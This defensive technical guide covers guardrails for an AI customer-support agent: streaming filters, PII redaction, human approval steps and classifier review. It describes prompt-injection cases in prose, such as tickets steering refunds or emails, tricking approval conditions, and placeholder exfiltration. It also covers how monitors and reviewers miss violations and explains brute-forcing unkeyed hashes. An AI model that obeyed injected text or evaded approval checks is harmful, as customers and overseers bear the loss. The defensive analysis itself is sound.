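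OpenAI recommends blocking guards when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel guards when low latency matters more than avoiding wasted work. The parallel default is reasonable for an agent that only answers questions, or whose first tools only read data, but it is wrong for the shop's chat. The ticket agent has little reason to use parallel guards because nobody is watching a screen while it works.

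### Filtering a reply while the model writes it

Many chat applications stream their replies, displaying the text in small pieces while the model is still writing. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* describes the main benefit as a shorter time to the first token. The model writes no faster, but the customer can start reading almost immediately. A filter that needs the whole reply therefore runs too late, because the customer may already have read a neighbour's address before the application can erase it.

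OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes two settings in its guardrails library. By default, all guardrails finish before the user receives any output. If the developer turns streaming on, the user receives text immediately while the output guardrails run in parallel, so violating content may briefly appear. OpenAI recommends streaming only for low-risk applications where speed matters.

NeMo Guardrails has an intermediate option that checks a reply in chunks. In NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the default chunk is 200 tokens, and each check also includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so the second check covers tokens 151 to 400. This overlap lets a rail read a sentence that crosses a chunk boundary. A violation spread over several paragraphs can still go undetected, because no single check contains all of it.

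The `stream_first` setting is on by default, so the customer receives each chunk before the rails have checked it. A 200-token chunk is about 150 English words, enough to contain a name, an address and an order history. If a rail then blocks the chunk, the stream ends with an error message, and NVIDIA leaves it to the application to handle the text already sent. With the setting off, the customer never receives blocked text but has to wait for a full chunk and its check. At 50 tokens per second, the wait for a 200-token chunk is four seconds plus the time for the check. Smaller chunks reduce the wait but give the filter less context. NVIDIA suggests 200 to 256 tokens for checks that depend on context and mentions 128 as a faster choice with a higher risk of missing violations that span chunks.

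*Stream Smarter and Safer* is inconsistent about this risk. One passage says that checking output chunk by chunk keeps unsafe partial outputs from reaching users. But the sample configuration leaves `stream_first` on, and the post says elsewhere that objectionable text may already have reached the user. The checks can keep unsafe content from users only when `stream_first` is off and the rails recognise the violation. `GuardrailsMiddleware` does not support streaming, so this choice does not arise.

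Filters that look for short patterns, such as email addresses, can do better. LangChain's middleware for personal data can filter an agent's stream as well as its finished messages. With `apply_to_output=True`, it covers text, tool-call arguments, tool outputs and snapshots of the agent's state, according to *PIIMiddleware* and LangChain's guardrails guide. LangChain holds back the last 128 characters of each piece of text until more arrives or the piece ends.

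Suppose 300 characters of a reply have arrived, and the last of them are `maria.lopez@exam`. This is not yet a complete email address, so the detector finds nothing. A filter that checked each fragment separately would send this one and then the next, `ple.com`, and the customer would see the whole address. LangChain's filter sends only the first 172 characters and holds the other 128, which include the unfinished address. When `ple.com` arrives, the detector runs on the held text plus the new fragment, finds `maria.lopez@example.com`, and replaces the whole address before any part of it is sent.

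This works for any match of up to 128 characters. Before such a match is complete, at most 127 of its characters have arrived, and all of them are still in the buffer. Longer matches can partly leak. If a developer adds a detector for a 200-character secret key, about 70 characters of the key may have been sent before the last one arrives. LangChain therefore advises keeping custom matches within 128 characters. The buffer also makes the displayed text lag about 0.6 seconds behind the model, at four characters per token and 50 tokens per second.

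TYPO3's *ADR-088*, a design record from a web content management system, describes a similar buffer for access keys and other credentials, with the accepted drawback that the end of each reply arrives in one piece when the stream finishes. If a single unbroken match grows beyond one megabyte, the software drops the middle of it, which damages the reply but does not reveal the secret.

A hold-back buffer needs a maximum length, but no fixed number of characters is enough to determine whether a paragraph is abusive or gives dangerous advice. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often use one filter for both input and output, although the tasks differ. An input filter has the complete text, while a streaming output filter must decide on a fragment. The paper says most existing streaming filters try to find the earliest point at which a reply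 has already become unsafe.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the reply at the end of each sentence. New text goes into a buffer that the user cannot see. When a sentence is complete, the guard judges the reply up to that point while the model writes the next sentence. The user receives the sentence once it has passed. The guard therefore blocks delivery to the user but runs in parallel with generation.

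Checking each piece while the model writes the next saves time because the guard is usually faster than the model. In Yu and colleagues' simulation, an average reply had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check would add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. At 160 tokens per second, the model needs 62.5 milliseconds to write a piece of ten tokens, so each check ends before the next piece is ready and only the last check adds a delay, of 36 milliseconds. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes a piece in about 31 milliseconds, slightly faster than the guard can check it, and the total delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. The simulation replayed finished replies at different speeds, so these figures do not include the network delays or queues of a live service.

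Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe replies within the first two sentences. It wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe replies at some point, and 15.2% on one of the sets, Safe-RLHF. A shop would probably get fewer false alarms, because safety test sets contain many borderline questions. Each false alarm would still cut off a customer's answer partway through.

Much of the gain came from training on incomplete replies. On WildGuardTest, a public test set, a version trained only on complete replies caught 61.3% of unsafe replies within two sentences, while the full version caught 88.7%. This supports Kavumba and colleagues' argument that filtering partial text is a different task. An ordinary filter run on a stream may therefore not be as accurate as its developer measured on finished text.

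All these buffers protect what people read. Tool calls are easier to control because the harness can wait for the complete arguments before it runs anything, even if the model streams them. A guard on `send_email` can therefore check the whole email before the harness sends it, without hold-backs or overlapping chunks.

### A single check before the reply

Guard developers disagree about whether an agent needs a check at every step. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents a family of small guard models and argues for using them once, just before the final reply. Its main reason is latency. Long tasks can involve dozens or hundreds of sequential tool calls, and a check after each would slow the agent noticeably. The most common frameworks also provide a hook before the reply, while their other hooks vary.

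The guard may also be more accurate because it receives the whole trajectory (the user's request, every tool call and result, and the draft reply). Some problems are visible only across several steps. For example, reading a customer's record and writing to an outside address may each be normal, but together they amount to a leak.

The laboratory tested the idea on OpenClaw, an agent that works across a user's applications. The table shows how many unsafe final replies got past the larger AgentDoG model and how many got past Llama Guard 3, an established content filter.

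| Test set | No guard | Llama Guard 3 | AgentDoG 1.5 (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawSafety | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| AgentHazard (one category) | 109 of 260 | 109 of 260 | 70 of 260 |
| CIK-Bench (selected cases) | 33 of 35 | 14 of 35 | 15 of 35 |

The advantage is clear on AgentHazard, where the harm is leaking hidden prompts and similar internal information. Llama Guard stopped none of those cases. On each of the other two sets, the guards differ by one case.

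A guard that checks the final reply runs after the agent has acted, so it cannot reverse a refund the agent has already issued. *AgentDoG 1.5* acknowledges this limit by evaluating only cases where blocking the final reply can still prevent the harm. It keeps 35 cases from CIK-Bench, because many of the original attacks do their damage earlier through outside side effects. The results therefore do not show how well the method protects an agent that spends money or deletes files.

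ClawSafety counts a case as unsafe if the agent's final reply indicates that it has completed a harmful financial action. Withholding that reply therefore improves the score, but it would not undo a real payment, and the user would not see the message that revealed it.

Based on the reported speeds, a complete check in *AgentDoG 1.5* takes about five seconds with the smallest model and eight to eleven with the larger one. The paper emphasises that its models produce their first token in under a second, but they write an analysis along with the judgment, on average 305 to 493 tokens in total. Llama Guard answers in three or four tokens, or about a tenth of a second, so it could check about 50 tool calls in the time AgentDoG's smallest model needs for one. A developer could also check only the tool calls that have side effects, which are two of the three in the shop's run.

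The same kind of model can work earlier in the loop. In Kachuee and colleagues' comparison, AgentDoG 1.5 reduced the success rate of Agent Security Bench attacks on GPT-5.6-Terra from 44.6% to 9.1%, compared with 13.2% for MAS-Guard. An attack in that test succeeds when the malicious tool runs, so the guard must have intervened before the tool call, not just before the reply. However, AgentDoG 1.5 also lowered the agent's performance on ordinary tasks below the threshold that MAS-Guard met.

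## How is personal data redacted, and where does it remain exposed?

Redaction replaces personal or secret data in a text with a placeholder, a mask or a hash. In the shop, it is mainly meant to keep customers' details away from the company that hosts the model and out of the logs. This is difficult because the agent still has to refund the right order and write to the right person.

### Detectors, strategies and defaults

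LangChain redacts personal data with `PIIMiddleware` (PII stands for personally identifiable information). According to LangChain, it has built-in detectors for email addresses, payment card numbers, IP addresses, MAC addresses (which identify network hardware) and web addresses. The list does not include names, phone numbers or postal addresses. For those, the developer supplies a custom detector, either a regular expression (a text pattern) or a function that finds the matches.

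The card detector looks for a 16-digit number and then applies the Luhn check, a checksum built into card numbers. The check doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total for a valid number is divisible by ten. Nine in ten arbitrary 16-digit numbers fail, so most parcel tracking numbers of that length are left unredacted. The pattern in LangChain's JavaScript source matches only four groups of four digits, so it misses 15-digit American Express cards, although a later line in the same function allows for 13 to 19 digits.

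The developer also chooses what happens to a match:

| Strategy | Email address | Card number |
|---|---|---|
| `redact` (default) | `[REDACTED_EMAIL]` | `[REDACTED_CREDIT_CARD]` |
| `mask` | `m***@example.com` | `****-****-****-5100` |
| `hash` | `<email_hash:a1b2c3d4>` | `<credit_card_hash:a1b2c3d4>` |
| `block` | raises an error | raises an error |

A masked email address can still identify a customer, because masking keeps the whole domain, which might be the customer's surname. Blocking is drastic for a support agent, because a customer who pastes a card number into a ticket would get no answer.

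By default, the middleware checks user messages but not the model's output or tool results. On ticket 4812, customer Maria Lopez's details arrive in a tool result, so they go to the model unchanged. To redact them, the shop has to set `apply_to_tool_results=True`. CopilotKit's *Guardrails & DLP*, a guide from a company that makes chat interfaces for agents, warns that tool results are a frequent source of leaks because they come from a business's own systems.

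In the JavaScript version, the output check rewrites the text of the model's reply but copies the reply's tool calls unchanged. Even with the check turned on, a neighbour's address in the apology email would therefore still go out.

### Why the hash offers little protection

A hash function turns any text into a short, fixed-length string, and always gives the same string for the same text. Replacing a customer's address with its hash lets an analyst see that she wrote five times without seeing the address. LangChain describes the hashed data as pseudonymous and suggests hashing for analytics and debugging.

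LangChain's hash uses no key. The JavaScript source applies SHA-256, a standard public hash function, to the matched text and keeps the first eight hexadecimal characters. Supermodel's reference page *_apply_hash_strategy()* reproduces the Python version, which does the same calculation. Although SHA-256 can't be reversed, anyone who sees the hash can test a guess at the original text by hashing the guess and comparing the results.

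Suppose an attacker obtains a log with a hashed card number and knows the card's first six and last four digits. This is realistic because the first six identify the issuer and are the same on many cards, and receipts often show the last four. The six unknown digits have 1,000,000 possible combinations, but only one in ten passes the Luhn check, which leaves 100,000 candidates. A laptop can hash them all in under a second. The hash's eight hexadecimal characters allow about 4.3 billion values, so the chance that any wrong candidate matches is only about 1 in 43,000.

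LangChain hashes the card number exactly as written, so the attacker must also try versions with spaces and with hyphens. That triples the work to 300,000 hashes, which is still trivial. Hashing the number as written also makes the hash less useful to the shop, because one card written in two ways gets two hashes. An attacker who knows only the last four digits faces 100 billion candidates, about 23 of which would match the hash by chance. Email addresses are easier to recover, because anyone with a list of likely customers can hash each address on it.

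A keyed hash mixes a secret into the calculation, so nobody without the key can test a guess. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a redaction system that computes the identifiers of paths, email addresses and similar values this way, with a new key for each session. To compile statistics across months, the shop would need a longer-lived key, stored where people with access to the logs cannot read it.

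### Placeholders that turn back into real values

Once the shop redacts tool results, the model receives `[REDACTED_EMAIL]` in place of Maria's address. It can still write an apology, but the only recipient it can pass to `send_email` is `[REDACTED_EMAIL]`, so the email fails.

Refunds can run into the same problem because `issue_refund` needs an order number. LangChain's built-in detectors would normally leave that number alone, but a broader detector might treat it as an account number and redact it. If Maria's ticket mentions one order for the lamp and another for a rug, plain redaction would then replace both numbers with the same label, and the model couldn't specify which order to refund.

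Reversible redaction keeps the real values in the harness. LangChain's *piiRedactionMiddleware*, part of its JavaScript library, documents one version. With a pattern for email addresses, it would handle Maria's address like this:

1. `read_ticket` returns the ticket with `maria.lopez@example.com` in it.
2. Before the next model call, the middleware searches all messages, including tool results and the arguments of earlier tool calls. It gives the address an identifier, such as `k3f9x2`, and stores the pair in a map. The model receives `[REDACTED_EMAIL_k3f9x2]`.
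3. The model proposes `send_email` with `[REDACTED_EMAIL_k3f9x2]` as the recipient.
4. The middleware finds the marker in the reply, looks it up in the map and puts the real address back.
5. `send_email` runs with the real address.

The company that hosts the model never receives the address, but the email still arrives. Two orders would get different identifiers, so the model could also choose between them.

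Replacing personal data with placeholders protects it from the model's host but not from prompt injection. An attacker could write a ticket that instructs the model to email a placeholder to an outsider. The model would never receive the real value, but the middleware would restore it just before the email tool ran, so the outsider would get it. Xia and Park's system checks that a placeholder exists, has the expected type and stays within its permitted scope before restoring the value. In a shop, a similar rule could allow customers' addresses in an email's recipient field but not in its body.

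LangChain has deprecated `piiRedactionMiddleware`, and its current JavaScript guide presents only `piiMiddleware`, the counterpart of `PIIMiddleware`. The strategies in `piiMiddleware` keep no map back to the original values, so they cannot restore them. A developer who wants reversible placeholders has to build them or find another tool.

### Where the data remains

The documentation for `piiRedactionMiddleware` states that it isolates data only from the model provider. It lists these places where personal data may remain:

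- saved checkpoints of the agent's state, in memory or in a database
- network traffic between the user's device and the application's server
- application logs and traces (step-by-step records of a run that developers use for debugging)
- tool arguments and tool responses
- the agent's final output

Much of this list results from where the middleware restores the data. It puts Maria's address back as soon as the model has replied and writes the restored message into the agent's state, so every component that later reads or saves the state gets the real address. If the shop restored the value inside a hook around the tool call, the stored reply would keep the placeholder, but the original tool result from `read_ticket` would still be in the state.

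Ma, Wu and Yan (2026) measured the effect of this timing in *BodhiPromptShield*. When their system restored values while the agent was still planning, 51.0% of the protected values were readable in the text released to the agent. When it waited until an authorised step needed them, 1.6% were readable. Waiting lowered the benchmark's helpfulness score by 0.11 points. The map also needs protection because it holds the sensitive values in one place, and Ma and colleagues don't claim that their prototype could withstand its theft.

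Frameworks differ in whether they redact the stored conversation. Condukt, another agent framework, redacts only the outgoing text and keeps the original messages in the session's history. `PIIMiddleware` replaces the original message in the state with the redacted one. Later checkpoints therefore contain less personal data, but tools can no longer read the real value from the state. A checkpoint or trace recorded between the tool's return and the redaction hook may still contain that value.

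An agent could also store less. *Purpose IR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether a notification is a meeting reminder. The agent may need the sender, time, place and phone number to decide, but the answer is only yes or no. The paper's system uses the user's request to determine which results may enter the agent's reusable state, and discards the rest. On 1,200 test cases across three agent frameworks, it scored 99.6% on privacy and completed 83.3% of the tasks. The shop's agent could similarly store "refund of $40 approved for the lamp" after the run and delete the ticket's text from its memory.

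Text can still reveal private facts after identifiers are removed. For example, a ticket about a broken lamp delivered to the only lighthouse in a small town identifies the customer without her name. Ma and colleagues gave people original or redacted text, without telling them which, and asked whether they could infer private facts from it. They could infer all the facts from the original text and 24% to 53% of them after redaction.

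### How accurate are the detectors?

A detector's recall is the share of the personal data that it finds, so data leaks when recall is low. Its precision is the share of its detections that are personal data, so low precision means that redaction removes text that the agent needs.

Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, tested four designs on 100 invented résumés containing 900 personal values. Patterns alone found 88.9% of the values but missed all 100 referees' names, because no pattern describes a name. Microsoft's Presidio, an open-source tool that combines patterns with a model that recognises names, found all 900 values, as did two designs that used such a model only for names. These three took 13 to 38 milliseconds per résumé, compared with about nine seconds for a typical call to the language model, so speed is no reason to rely on patterns alone.

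The perfect scores are weak evidence of how well redaction would work on real tickets, though, because all the résumés had the same layout, the referees had only five different names between them, and the developers had added their own patterns for street addresses, postcodes and birth dates. But one of the developers' rules would suit the shop well. The application already has the name of the person whose résumé it is processing, so it searches the text for that name. The shop's database also holds Maria's name, so an exact search would find it in her ticket but would miss her neighbour's name.

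*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) sets a much harder test, with 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages and 51 types of personal data. In the table, F1 combines precision and recall into one score with a maximum of 1. The most sensitive data includes religion, health, criminal records and dates of birth.

| Detector | F1, all data | Recall, most sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.20 | 0.07 |
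| GLiNER | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

This test somewhat underrates tools with few categories, because it counts a detection only if the type is also right. For redaction, mislabeling a passport number as an account number hardly matters as long as the tool removes it. Even so, the best detector missed almost a quarter of the most sensitive data. The two general language models at the bottom are no longer current, and newer ones may do better, but using a hosted model as the detector means sending it the data the shop wants to withhold. Privacy Filter is small enough to run on a laptop.

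Accuracy also varies greatly by type of personal data. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) reports that Presidio detected email addresses perfectly on two datasets, but its precision and recall for locations were only between 0.52 and 0.62. For dates, recall was 1.00 and precision 0.13, so roughly seven in eight of the dates it masked were not personal data. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) measured a precision of about 0.25 for Presidio on transcripts of maths lessons, where it mistook mathematical notation for identifiers. A shop's tickets are full of delivery dates, prices and order codes, so the shop should test a detector on its own tickets before using it.

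No detector can settle what counts as personal data. In *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), 85 people were asked to redact documents. They removed 89.4% of the items that the researchers considered sensitive in any context, but only 47.7% of those whose sensitivity depended on context. Some people removed nearly all of the context-dependent items and others hardly any. In its model card for Privacy Filter, OpenAI (2026) warns that the model does not guarantee anonymity or legal compliance and may miss uncommon names, initials and new formats of access keys. OpenAI adds that a company with a different definition of personal data has to retrain the model.

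### What redaction does to the agent's work

Redaction often reduces usefulness only slightly on text-only tasks. *Redakto* (2026) found no substantial loss of usefulness in most cases. However, *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found a severe drop on tasks that required combining facts from several retrieved documents, because placeholders hid the names that connect them.

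Redaction can reduce task success far more for agents that call tools. Xia and Park gave four models 200 tasks involving private file paths and similar values. With the original text, the models completed 93.5% to 100% of the tasks. With generic labels such as "PATH", every model completed only 2.5%. Numbered placeholders that the system could swap back for the original values raised this to only 20.5% to 38.5%. Placeholders that also kept useful details, such as the folder's role and the `.pdf` ending, raised it to 89.5% to 100%. The tasks depended heavily on paths, so a support agent would probably lose less. Still, the experiment shows that restoring the value afterwards is not enough if the model can't tell what the placeholder stands for.

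Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection*, isolated the effect of restoration in an agent that wrote and ran database queries on hospital records. The agent answered 4.83% of the questions correctly without restoration and 84.17% with it. Private values reached the outside model in 1% of the runs, compared with 78.5% without any redaction. In a second test, on product searches, one-way masking still leaked values in up to 22.67% of runs, because the search tool's results put them back into the conversation. The shop's payment system could do the same if its confirmation repeats Maria's name and email address, so the redactor must check every tool result as well as the ticket.

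The benefit of restoring redacted data depends on how many tasks need the private value. *PrivacyGuard* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone. Restorable placeholders raised the task success rate by 6.5 percentage points over deleting the data. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.5 to 14.5, so the true effect could be zero. The two methods had the same result on 107 of the 138 tasks.

The shop can avoid much of the conflict by changing its tools. `send_email` could take a ticket number instead of an address, and ordinary code could look up the recipient in the database. `read_ticket` could then leave out Maria's email and postal addresses, since the model wouldn't need them. This design needs no detector for those fields and no map of placeholders, and a prompt injection in a ticket couldn't redirect the email to an outsider. The design is less flexible, though, because the agent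 couldn't send the confirmation to Maria's partner if she asked. The free text of her message still needs redaction, because customers can write anything there.

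## How do approval steps work, and do people review well?

An approval step is a guard that pauses the run until a person accepts, edits or rejects a proposed tool call. LangChain calls it one of the most effective guardrails for high-stakes decisions and suggests it for financial transactions and messages to outsiders, which in the shop means refunds and emails. Pausing works well if developers avoid a few mistakes, but in most published tests people review badly.

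### Pausing and resuming a run

Suppose a supervisor has to approve refunds above $100. In the Python version of OpenAI's SDK, the developer can attach that condition to the tool:

```python
async def over_limit(_ctx, params, _call_id) -> bool:
    return params["amount"] > 100

@function_tool(needs_approval=over_limit)
async def issue_refund(order: str, amount: float) -> str:
    ...
```

Following the process in OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the injected $1,000 refund on ticket 4812 would go like this:

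1. The model proposes `issue_refund` for $1,000. The SDK calls `over_limit`, which returns true, and finds no earlier decision on this call.
2. The SDK doesn't run the tool. It pauses the run and returns a list called `interruptions`, with the name of the agent, the tool and its arguments.
3. The application converts the run into a `RunState` object, saves it in a database and notifies the supervisor. The program can then shut down.
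4. When the supervisor decides, the application loads the state and calls `state.approve` or `state.reject`.
5. The application passes the state back to the SDK, and the same run continues. The tool now runs, or the model receives a rejection message.

The application has to continue the saved run. If it started a new turn with the message "approved", the model would have to propose the refund again and might choose a different amount.

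An approval normally covers one call. With `always_approve=True`, it also covers later calls to the same tool. The JavaScript edition of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that such decisions survive saving and reloading. A supervisor who approved a $150 refund this way would also have approved a $1,000 refund later in the run.

The condition that triggers approval can also be a weak point. In one of OpenAI's examples, an email needs approval only if its subject contains the word "refund". The model writes the subject, so an attacker could avoid approval by planting an instruction in a ticket to use a different word.

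LangChain's version is a ready-made component, `HumanInTheLoopMiddleware`. The developer lists the tools that need review and adds a checkpointer, which saves the agent's state during the wait. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes four possible decisions:

- `approve` runs the call as proposed.
- `edit` changes the arguments first, so the supervisor could cut the $1,000 to $40.
- `reject` sends the reviewer's feedback to the model, and the tool does not run.
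- `respond` supplies the tool's result, for tools whose purpose is to ask a person something.

LangChain warns against using `respond` to refuse an action, because the model receives the reviewer's answer as a successful result. It also recommends small edits, since a large one may cause the model to reconsider its approach and call the tool again. By default, the middleware notifies the model that a reviewer replaced the call, so the apology email is less likely to promise the original amount.

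In the Claude Agent SDK, the developer supplies a function, `canUseTool`, that can allow a tool call, allow it with changed arguments, or deny it with an explanation. The agent waits for the function to return, indefinitely if necessary, but only while the program keeps running. For longer waits, Anthropic recommends the "defer" decision of a `PreToolUse` hook, which lets the program exit. `canUseTool` comes last in a series of permission checks, and Anthropic warns that calls approved by an earlier check never reach it. If a developer puts `issue_refund` on the list of allowed tools, for example, the supervisor will not receive any refund requests.

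### Several calls, long waits and repeated code

If a model proposes three refunds in one reply, LangChain by default pauses once for all of them and expects a list of decisions in the same order. If the shop's approval page sorted the refunds by amount and returned the decisions in that order, the supervisor's rejection could apply to the wrong refund. LangChain recommends its newer per-call mode, which ties each decision to an identifier. In this mode, if the application sends several decisions together and one is invalid, the tools for the others may run while their requests still appear as pending. A supervisor who answered those requests again would pay the refunds twice. The application should therefore validate all the decisions first or send them one at a time.

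The facts may change during a long wait for approval. If the agent proposes a refund on Friday and the supervisor approves it on Monday, a colleague may have refunded the same order by phone in between. LangChain advises rereading prices, stock and policies just before acting. In the shop, `issue_refund` should itself check for an earlier refund. The shop could also let requests expire. It should then block the expired requests, as OpenAI recommends for cybersecurity actions whose review times out. The agent's code may also change during the wait, so OpenAI suggests saving a version marker with the state and resuming with the matching code.

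LangChain evaluates the approval condition again when a paused run resumes. If the call no longer needs approval, the tool runs and the middleware ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. Suppose the condition reads the $100 limit from a settings page, and a manager raises the limit to $1,500 while the $1,000 refund is waiting for approval. If the supervisor then rejects the refund, the agent pays it anyway. To avoid this, the condition should use only the call's arguments and values that stay fixed during the wait.

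Another problem is that LangGraph, the library that handles pauses for LangChain, resumes by restarting the whole node (one step of the workflow), so any code before the pause runs again. If that code emails the supervisor, the supervisor gets a second email after deciding, and if it creates a refund record, there may be two. LangChain advises putting such actions after the pause, moving them to a separate node, or making them safe to repeat. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a question on LangChain's forum, Setu calls splitting a node in two "ceremony forced by the runtime". Setu's team had found an internal flag that marks a resumed run, but ordinary retries set it too.

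LangGraph also pauses by raising an exception. A general error handler around the pause would catch that exception, and the run would never pause.

Sub-agents complicate approval. Suppose the shop's reception agent calls the refund specialist as a tool. In OpenAI's SDK, the specialist's approval request appears among the interruptions of the reception agent's run, and the application has to resume that run rather than the specialist's. In LangGraph, resuming restarts both the specialist's node and the outer node that called it from the beginning. In the Claude Agent SDK, if the main session uses `bypassPermissions`, the mode that skips nearly all prompts, its sub-agents inherit it. Anthropic warns that a sub-agent's behavior may be less constrained than the main agent's.

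### What a reviewer needs to see

The supervisor can't judge a request from "The agent wants to issue a refund" alone. They need the amount and the order number, and they should also see that the lamp cost $40 and that the only evidence for a goodwill payment is the customer's own message.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how such information affects decisions. In one scenario, a user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injected note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so a reviewer can spot the problem only from the file's history.

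The study had 80 volunteers, 20 for each type of prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
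| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last prompt quoted the user's restriction, showed the exact call, and stated in one place that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, with links to the events that proved it. Its advantage over the plain log is uncertain, because the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points with a 95% interval that includes zero. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts in any form, which also doubled the time they needed.

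The summary of an action's consequences has to come from a record that the agent can't write to, because a manipulated agent could describe its own action as harmless. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. For violations that depended on earlier steps, it detected 86.2% with complete records and 63.8% with partial ones. A reviewer who trusts the summary will probably miss any violation that the monitor doesn't detect.

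Reviewers also need to know whether they can undo an action. The shop can delete a draft email but can't recall one it has sent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems show more clearly which actions can be undone and separate rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. With OpenAI's `always_reject` option, the supervisor could block the refund tool for the rest of the run, so the model couldn't split the $1,000 into smaller refunds.

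Many real approval prompts fall short of this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 31 cases the prompt showed a command but not its effect, such as `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

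### How carefully people review

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the permission requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The rejected plans show that users do push back when a decision seems to deserve thought.

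Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a command that was meant to be obviously dangerous. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic used the result to promote its automated alternative to permission prompts.

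Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did better, stopping 45% of the unsafe requests even with the short description. But reviewing was their only task, and half of the requests were unsafe. A supervisor who gets one fraudulent refund among hundreds of honest ones is more like Anthropic's testers.

People who review code written by agents also show signs of habituation. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that approval rates rose over time by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub Copilot's code, and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of code from another agent, Devin. The reviewers' comments suggest that the rise reflects declining scrutiny, not just well-founded trust. However, among reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably, 35% became stricter.

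Experienced users may also supervise agents differently. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users both auto-approve actions and interrupt the agent more often.

Prompting people less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

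| | Approve every action | Set rules first |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 39.6% |
| Prompts about unrequested actions approved | 40.3% | 66.8% |

The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved most of what the agent asked about. Yan's study doesn't establish why. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, or thought a lounge pass was a reasonable idea. The last two rates are also not fully comparable, because people who chose "never" for a category got no prompts about it. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that people examine each prompt more closely when they get fewer of them.

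### Letting a classifier review actions

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a model that checks the agent's actions. Anthropic made it the default on most paid plans in August 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it later became the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Applications built with the Claude Agent SDK don't start in auto mode, so the shop would have to turn it on.

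Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Most other actions go to a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length about the actions the first flagged. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, so neither the agent's arguments nor text in a document can lead it to a bad decision. A separate filter scans tool results for injections and adds a warning for the agent.

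If the classifier blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. If nobody is available, the run ends.

| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked by mistake (10,000 cases) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real unauthorised actions missed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data theft missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

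The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but treated the user's consent as covering more than it did. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwriting the project's history.

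These figures describe an early version. In the later experiment with the 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The safety company Apollo Research also attacked the classifier, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it.

The main objection to auto mode is that it may be worse than a careful person. Anthropic concedes that it is not a drop-in replacement for careful review on high-stakes infrastructure. The experiment shows only that auto mode does better than people who approve prompts without careful review.

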